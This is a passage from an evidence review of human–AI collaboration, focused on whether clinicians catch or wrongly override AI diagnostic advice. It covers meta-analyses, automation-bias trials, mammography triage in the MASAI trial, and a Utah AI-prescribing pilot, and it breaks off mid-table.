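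Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks and held the AI's accuracy at 73%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures. On the hotel reviews, they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

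Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Skill also matters for a simpler reason. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and over many cases it is more often the more accurate one. Someone less accurate than the AI who always backs their own judgement will therefore overrule it wrongly more often than rightly. To improve on the AI's decisions, they must choose well when to overrule it, which is hard for someone who is not very good at the task.

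The studies varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any one hospital or office. Most measured only one outcome, such as accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

The studies also predate current models, and most tested traditional rather than generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code the studies. They had collected 420 papers by late October. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

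The second figure is based on only 171 of 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments with generative AI never tested the AI alone. Without that test, an experiment that shows AI helps people cannot also show that people help the AI. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, it uses an almost entirely different set of studies from the first, so the agreement between the two figures gives some support to both.

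There is less evidence on language models in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a model scored about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians without one. But the expected range of results in a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model by itself.

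*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies of many kinds of medical AI, gives a more positive impression, since most of the studies reported benefits for teams. But they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and a reported benefit may only mean that the team did better than the doctor alone.

### Inside seven clinical studies

Averages do not show whether teams fail because people correct too few of the AI's errors or because they spoil too many of its correct outputs. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Their published counts are enough to calculate *c* and *w* for each study. The last column gives the highest *w* at which the clinicians would not have lowered the AI's accuracy.

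| Task | AI alone | Doctors alone | Together | AI errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*w*) | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 12% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 83% | 73% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 10% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 81% | 78% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 9% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 16% |
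| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 16% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 25% |

The last three studies found synergy, and they are also the three in which doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. This matches the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, although seven studies can only illustrate it. The gain ranges from under 2 percentage points for colitis to 9 for the spinal X-rays, one of the smallest studies, with seven orthopaedic surgeons and 12 images.

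Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. The problem seems to have been different in at least the knee MRI study, where more deference to the AI would have made the team more accurate. The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, a larger share than in the successful colorectal study, but the team failed because they also gave wrong final answers in a fifth of the cases the AI got right. In 284 readings, the radiologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them.

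Doctors mostly stuck to their wrong first answers in all five studies that used a simulated AI. In the two studies that used a real AI (colorectal and spinal), they switched to its correct answer about four times out of five. Seven studies on different tasks are too few to tell whether the simulation explains the difference. But they show that warning doctors about automation bias would address only part of the problem, and might make results worse in some departments.

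### Learning when to override

A radiologist can become more selective only by finding out where the software tends to fail, and most experiments give people little chance to do so. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

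The difference between studies with and without feedback was clearest when the AI explained its output. In those studies, synergy was negative without feedback (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11) and tentatively positive with it (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), though the second interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

It is plausible that an explanation makes an AI's output more persuasive whether or not the output is correct, and that people can discount bad explanations only after seeing some fail. An experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is consistent with the first idea. Participants relied on the AI more when a language model explained its prediction, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed.

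The evidence on feedback is correlational, because none of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without it. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes. Studies that provide feedback may differ in other ways, although the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues controlled for the other study characteristics one at a time. Most studies also report only average performance over a session, which may hide learning between early and later cases. In three studies for which the researchers had data on each case, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI if the task gave them useful signals. An experiment that randomly assigned feedback would resolve much of this uncertainty.

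If the effect is real, it is a problem for the many workplaces that resemble the unfavourable experiments. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. A radiologist may never hear how a patient fared. A benefits officer finds out only about the claimants they investigate, so they can learn that high scores are often wrong but not that low scores miss fraud. To give staff a fair chance to learn, a hospital would have to send confirmed diagnoses back to the people who read the scans, including those on which they agreed with the software, and a benefits agency would have to investigate some low-scoring claims at random.

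### Whether the experiments were fair to people

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, raise the more basic objection that many experiments give participants no way to find the right answer. They test whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what the researchers provided. The test applied to 39 of the 46 studies they examined, which covered AI-assisted decisions and were published between 2018 and 2021. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 passed the test in at least one version of the experiment.

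One of their examples is an imagined study in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be late. Participants see the AI's "confidence" but do not learn how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure measures, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. If participants then follow wrong predictions, the researchers cannot fairly call it overreliance. In 25 of the 39 real studies, researchers also judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay.

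This criticism undermines the explanation that people are biased, and with it the prediction that well-informed professionals would fail in the same way. It does not change the average results. If a team scored lower than the AI alone, it did so whether or not the participants had a fair chance. The criticism is also less reassuring for a benefits office where staff see a name and a score. They often do not know how many claimants cheat or how reliable a score of 80 is, so a badly specified experiment may model their job fairly well.

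### When the person can question the AI

The most favourable recent evidence comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, so people working with either model did better than the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so copying its answers cannot explain all of the improvement.

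Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with explanations from an AI. Those teams also did better on average than either partner alone, but the gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams achieved only 21–38% of the improvement possible for someone who always knew which partner to believe. On a test of logical reasoning, the teams' advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for the particular choice of questions.

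Being able to ask questions may therefore raise *c* in a way that a flag or a score cannot. But the comparison is indirect because the two datasets differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Both chatbots are also far weaker than current ones, and people can add little to a model that answers nearly all such questions correctly.

Research has also found that the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. Those who were better at inferring what information the model had benefited more from working with it, but were no better at solving problems alone. An employer who picks overseers only for their skill at the task may therefore miss some of the people most able to work with the system. A better test would give candidates cases that include some of the AI's known errors, and count both the errors they correct and the correct outputs they wrongly change.

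## Do doctors notice when the AI is wrong?

Doctors notice some of an AI system's errors, but in experiments they miss many, including some in cases they could have judged correctly alone. They also reject correct advice. Most of the evidence comes from tests with far more errors than doctors would see in a clinic, and they probably catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

### A system that gradually failed

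In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. The researchers told them that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

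The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they got worse over time. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people did before seeing its advice. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants corrected 58% of its errors there, compared with the roughly 50% they would have corrected by guessing at random.

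Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

The researchers point out several limits. Many participants were still in training, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI's reliability only fell, and it fell quickly, so the results may not apply to subtle or intermittent faults. The order of the blocks may also have affected the results. In the last block, the effect of the AI's errors is hard to separate from the effect of the mismatched pictures. Participants also worked in a quiet room without a patient, vital signs or other duties.

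### Why participants doubted themselves first

Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterwards. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, but their confidence in those answers had dropped by the third block. Trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants question their own judgement before they questioned the AI's.

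Deferring to the AI would have been reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings, believes the AI is right about 96%, and assumes their errors are independent. The doctor should then expect to disagree with the AI on about 22 recordings in 100 and the AI to be right in about 19 of those, so it makes sense to defer in any single disagreement.

The failure shows up in the number of disagreements. This doctor should disagree with a working AI on about two recordings in ten, with an AI that is right half the time on about five, and with an AI that is always wrong on about eight. To notice the change, doctors have to keep count across cases, and participants had neither a tally nor the correct answers. A hospital could keep that count automatically. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians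 under time pressure.

Information about outcomes alone may not be enough for doctors to notice that the AI is wrong. DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors did not realise that a treatment was useless, even with evidence that their patients had not recovered. They were no better than lay people at spotting the AI's classification errors.

Doctors may accept a recommendation even when they trust it less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them. A hospital that only surveys its staff about trust could therefore miss a good deal of automation bias.

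### Does judging first help?

The participants who had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation were testing a method called cognitive forcing. The argument for it is that doctors who have to commit to an answer must examine the evidence, and can then use the AI's advice to revise their view rather than as a starting point. The Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), calls this order of work "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer".

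Some evidence supports having doctors assess a case themselves before they see the AI's output. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* cites an experiment by Kunar in which people made fewer errors if they saw a computer's marks only after examining the mammogram themselves. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in the study's scenario had formed an independent assessment first. The practice might also help doctors keep their skills.

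Schlicker and colleagues expected the group that judged before seeing the AI's recommendation to catch more of the AI's errors. Instead, that group scored 52% in the last block, while the group that saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The group that judged first did better on its initial answers than on its final ones, so some participants must have changed right answers to wrong ones. The mismatched pictures can't fully explain this, because participants also saw them when giving their initial answers.

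This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but each group had only 24 people. The published averages and spreads imply that the 95% interval for the difference in the last block runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The result is evidence against a large benefit from judging first, at least with a system that fails this badly.

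A doctor's first judgement protects the patient only if the doctor is willing to keep it when the AI disagrees. Participants could change their answers freely, and each disagreement with a supposedly excellent system may have given them another reason to doubt themselves.

Doctors can also stick to a wrong first judgement. In the knee MRI study discussed earlier, radiologists mostly kept their wrong first answers when the AI was right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis, but did little for those who had. So judging a case before seeing the AI's advice could make correct advice less useful without making doctors much better at rejecting bad advice.

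A fairer test would randomly assign practising specialists to judge each case before seeing the AI's advice, after seeing it, or without it. They would have the usual patient information and would know that checking the AI was part of their job. The AI would perform normally for most of them and start to fail at a random point for the rest, without mismatched pictures. The researchers would count corrected errors and rejected correct advice separately. The test could also include a group in which every disagreement goes to a second reader, so that the doctor's first judgement still matters if the doctor then defers to the AI.

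German breast screening already routinely uses an arrangement that resembles judging first. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious, the software alerts the radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists can evidently still use advice after they have judged a case. However, these alerts catch radiologists' mistakes, so the results don't show whether judging first helps radiologists notice the software's mistakes.

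### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known earlier benchmark. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten were all correct, which gave the supposed AI some credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

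Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

These figures are far worse than the 58% for heart sounds, but the two aren't directly comparable because BI-RADS has more than two categories, so a guess is less likely to be right. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone on the same cases, or how much of the gap came from correct suggestions helping them.

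In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers did not invent the AI's errors, but they chose cases so that it was wrong in nearly half of them. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI.

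In this test, the AI's false flags did not harm readers' accuracy the way its missing flags did. On the 14 cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Everyone read without the AI first, so the order may have contributed to both results.

Incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, according to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026). This effect may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. In an experiment described in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the same wrong advice impaired physicians' performance about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

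### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and checking it can take almost as much work as making the diagnosis. Training doctors in how these models fail is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output.

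The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered the original recommendations. The other was offered a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning.

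| | Original advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the cases with sound advice. If the whole loss in reasoning came from the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

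The trial's paper attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial's design can't show how much of the loss automation bias explains. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the group with flawed advice also went without correct advice on three cases. Even a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would have missed help that the other group received. A third group without AI would have made it possible to separate the harm from bad advice from the effect of missing good advice. Sánchez adds that the trial also had no untrained group. The course did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but they might have done worse without it.

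A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to make physicians more selective about following AI advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, shown to set realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for the specific recommendation, shown as a number with a traffic-light colour. This rating was based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

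Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to large. The gain is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, but the trials used different models and participants, so the comparison doesn't show that the cues undo half the loss.

Besides prompting a physician to pay attention, the traffic light in effect gives a second opinion from three other AI systems. Researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, which may have made them fairly easy for those systems to recognise. The systems would help less with a natural error that all the models tend to make, and a green light might then make the physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

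Simple warnings alone may have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a warning made lay participants less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But a general warning may also lead people to reject good advice.

### Ignoring advice that is right

Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, studied an AI that flags severe narrowing of the heart's aortic valve from ultrasound measurements. Five US cardiologists each read 200 heart scans with and without the AI. An independent panel had judged 100 of the scans to show severe disease, and the AI flagged all 100.

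On average, the cardiologists found 79.4% of severe cases without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A cardiologist who accepted every flag from the AI would have missed none. The cardiologists' remaining errors were mostly in patients whose blood flow measurements suggested milder disease than they had. They read about a quarter faster with the AI.

The published figures also imply how often they diagnosed severe disease in the other 100 scans:

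| Average errors in 200 scans | Severe cases missed | Others called severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist alone | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Cardiologist with AI | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| AI alone | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The AI's 18 false positives were all moderate cases, and the cardiologists correctly rejected many of them. But they also dismissed 16 correct flags on average, and missing severe disease is probably more harmful than a false alarm because untreated patients often die of it.

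Their caution was defensible, though. The software applies clinical guideline thresholds that overlap with the study's definition of severe disease, which made a perfect score easier to reach. In an earlier US group of patients, it had found only 82.2% of severe cases. The developer, Echo IQ, sponsored the study, and Playford and colleagues include one of its employees and two of its paid consultants. These ties make the perfect score a little less persuasive, but Echo IQ had no obvious interest in finding that its product did not significantly improve diagnosis.

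*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) also found that examiners looking for early cancer in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts were especially reluctant to trust the AI.

A hospital has to count both the wrong advice that doctors follow and the correct advice they reject, because it can reduce either error by making the other worse. If it counted only the first, it could improve its figures by telling doctors to distrust the software, even though they would then reject more correct advice. Telling them to follow every flag would have the opposite effect. The formula for team accuracy includes both errors for this reason.

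Doctors can err by following wrong AI advice or by rejecting correct advice, but reducing one error need not increase the other. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured both errors in the diagnosis of ear infections. Medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to make each error. Telling them to trust the AI either more or less would reduce one error but increase the other, whereas better diagnostic skill could reduce both.

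### From the laboratory to the clinic

AI advice was wrong in half the heart recordings overall, half the cases in the flawed-advice group of the first language-model trial, and 12 of the 40 main mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A system in clinical use should be wrong much less often. The lower error rate has opposite effects on the share of errors that doctors catch and on the total harm.

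Doctors probably catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, readers missed more of the same cancers when 1% of cases had cancer than when 50% did. The readers believed that the rare cancers belonged to real patients, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the difference. Looking for an AI's rare errors is a similar task, although those errors are not the same as cancers. Cancers missed by a good AI are especially rare, because few cases have cancer and the AI misses few of those.

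When an AI makes fewer errors, there are also fewer chances for harm. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of 100 laboratory cases and doctors correct half of those errors, leaving 15. If it is wrong in 2 of 100 clinical cases and doctors correct only a quarter of those errors, an average of 1.5 remain. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate both how often over-reliance harms patients and how good doctors are at catching errors.

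Working conditions also differ between experiments and clinics. Fatigue, interruptions and time pressure should make doctors in a clinic worse at noticing errors, as should months of using a system that is nearly always right. Participants in an experiment may also suspect that they are being tested and look harder. But clinicians can examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, and they may learn where the system tends to fail. The net effect will vary by job. A radiologist with a long worklist and little patient contact has less to gain from the extra information than a physician on a ward.

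Errors that researchers create by reversing a correct answer on an easy case may also be easier to spot than those a real system makes on an ambiguous scan. Still, doctors can catch some errors that real systems make. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) counted 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. That count leaves out AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't measure what share they caught.

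Evidence from everyday work is more limited, but it includes both kinds of error. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), a randomised trial in real clinics, staff said they quickly dismissed most of the AI's false positives. Some patients turned out to have cancer after staff had dismissed the AI's flags, although the researchers knew of only a few definite mistakes by staff.

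In a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that senior physicians nevertheless found more inaccuracies, none of them planted, in the AI's drafts.

The German screening data come closest to testing whether doctors notice the AI's errors when errors are rare, but the results are ambiguous. Radiologists working with the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that it had marked as normal, or 13 per 100,000. Radiologists in the comparison group found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 23 per 100,000. Those working with the AI may have missed cancers because the "normal" label reassured them, much as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. But the counts are small, and the two groups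 of examinations were not equivalent, partly because of how radiologists chose to use the software. Radiologists in both groups also sent about 5% of the examinations marked normal for further discussion, so those working with the AI had not simply stopped checking them.

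## How can doctors and AI divide clinical work?

Doctors and AI can divide clinical work in at least four ways. The AI can give an opinion after the doctor does, give one before the doctor does, sort cases by how much attention they need, or act alone within set limits. The best evidence is for sorting, and comes from a large randomised trial in breast screening. AI opinions have made doctors more accurate in simulated cases, but the trials below found no evidence that doctors and AI together do better than the AI alone. There is little evidence yet on how safely AI can prescribe by itself.

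Anna, a hypothetical 54-year-old woman, sees her family doctor about breathlessness, goes for a routine mammogram and wants treatment for acne. Arrangements for dividing this work between doctors and AI differ in who examines her case first and whether a doctor examines it at all.

### Opinions before and after the doctor's own

When the AI gives a second opinion, the doctor writes down the likely diagnoses and next steps, then sees the AI's list and decides whether to change anything. When the AI goes first, the doctor reads its list before writing their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

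The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed the case, then produced a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. The doctor could then question the AI. Doctors in the second-opinion group first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases and Google. These answers served as the baseline for doctors without AI.

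Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher with the AI first (95% interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points higher with the AI second (4.0 to 9.6). The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract, which probably rounds the median of 89.5%. Doctors with AI therefore scored no higher than the AI alone, but the differences between them were not statistically significant, and the AI's score is based on only 30 answers.

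Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, but the trial could only detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the parts that would matter most to Anna, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This doesn't settle which order is safer, because the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and any order that led them to follow it more would tend to raise their scores. A hospital also needs to know which order better protects Anna when the AI is wrong.

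After doctors saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or 8% of the total. Some of the gains may have come from taking another look, since no comparison group revised its answers without AI.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that written cases favour the AI, because another clinician has already examined the patient and written up the findings. Anna's doctor might first have to ask whether her breathlessness gets worse when she lies down, and only then could anyone reason from the answer.

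A trial with spoken consultations partly answers this objection. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, a separate AI followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. With this setup, Anna's doctor would get the AI's opinion while still forming their own.

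Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). The improvement in their first choice was smaller and not significant. An exploratory comparison with the AI alone found no evidence of synergy. The benefit in everyday practice may be smaller, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let doctors look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

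The AI still ran when doctors could not see it, so the published counts can be used to estimate how much its main suggestion influenced the doctors.

| AI's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, AI hidden | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it, AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing the AI's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and about 16 points when it was wrong. The numbers are small, and the increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. But the results suggest that doctors gained mainly because the AI was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The 57% overstates the AI's influence, since doctors who were not shown the wrong suggestion often made the same mistake.

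### Sorting mammograms by risk

When AI sorts cases, it affects how many people examine Anna's mammogram, and in what order, but leaves the decision about cancer to them. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure. If Anna were in the AI group, it would go like this:

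1. After a radiographer takes the images, the AI gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its calibration puts about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the mammogram if the score is between 1 and 9. Two radiologists read it if the score is 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but the software hides these marks until the radiologist turns them on at the end of the reading.
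4. The radiologist clears Anna or recalls her for further tests, and can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. If her score is in the top 1%, the radiologist has instructions to recall her unless the finding is obviously a false positive.

The software failed to analyse the mammograms of 342 women, so the usual two readers examined them instead. The handover worked as it should because the failure was visible and the hospital still had people who could read the scans.

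If nine in ten women need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average falls from 2 readings per woman to 1.1, a cut of 45%, close to the actual cut of 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of two years' follow-up.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
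| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces them. It did achieve its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

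The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. Finding more cancers at screening raises this share even if some would not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining difference could be overdiagnosis, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are among the less dangerous kinds. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds and longer follow-up would show how much early detection helped these women.

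A wrong low score could harm Anna because she would lose the second reader, and the remaining reader would see a score suggesting that she was probably healthy. The trial can't separate these harms from the benefits of the AI's marks, but its overall results make it unlikely that the harms outweighed the benefits. The trial also didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show synergy.

Few medical AI systems have evidence this good. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices cleared in the US by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

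A screening programme could go further and have no radiologist read low-risk mammograms. If Anna's score were low, the AI would in effect be acting alone. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a study of such a strategy, in which workload fell by 62% for standard digital mammograms and 66% for three-dimensional ones. Cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women with the standard images, but more women were recalled. The researchers called for further study of the legal and safety questions.

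### Prescribing without a doctor's visit

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physician review becomes less strict as the number of patients grows.

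If Anna is the 50th patient, a physician must approve her prescription before it takes effect. If she is the 300th, a physician reviews the AI's decision afterwards. From the 501st patient on, physicians check only a weekly sample, so they may never look at her case.

Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewal gives the AI less discretion, because it continues a treatment that someone has already chosen. But a patient's condition can change, so an AI that renews Anna's blood pressure tablets has to recognise when she should see a doctor instead.

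Early review is good at finding common faults. If the acne AI overlooked a relevant allergy in one patient in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly include such an error. Rare harms are much harder to find. Suppose each patient has the same independent risk *r* of a serious harm. The chance that at least one of *n* patients suffers it is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| True risk of harm | Chance of at least one harm in 100 patients | Chance in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
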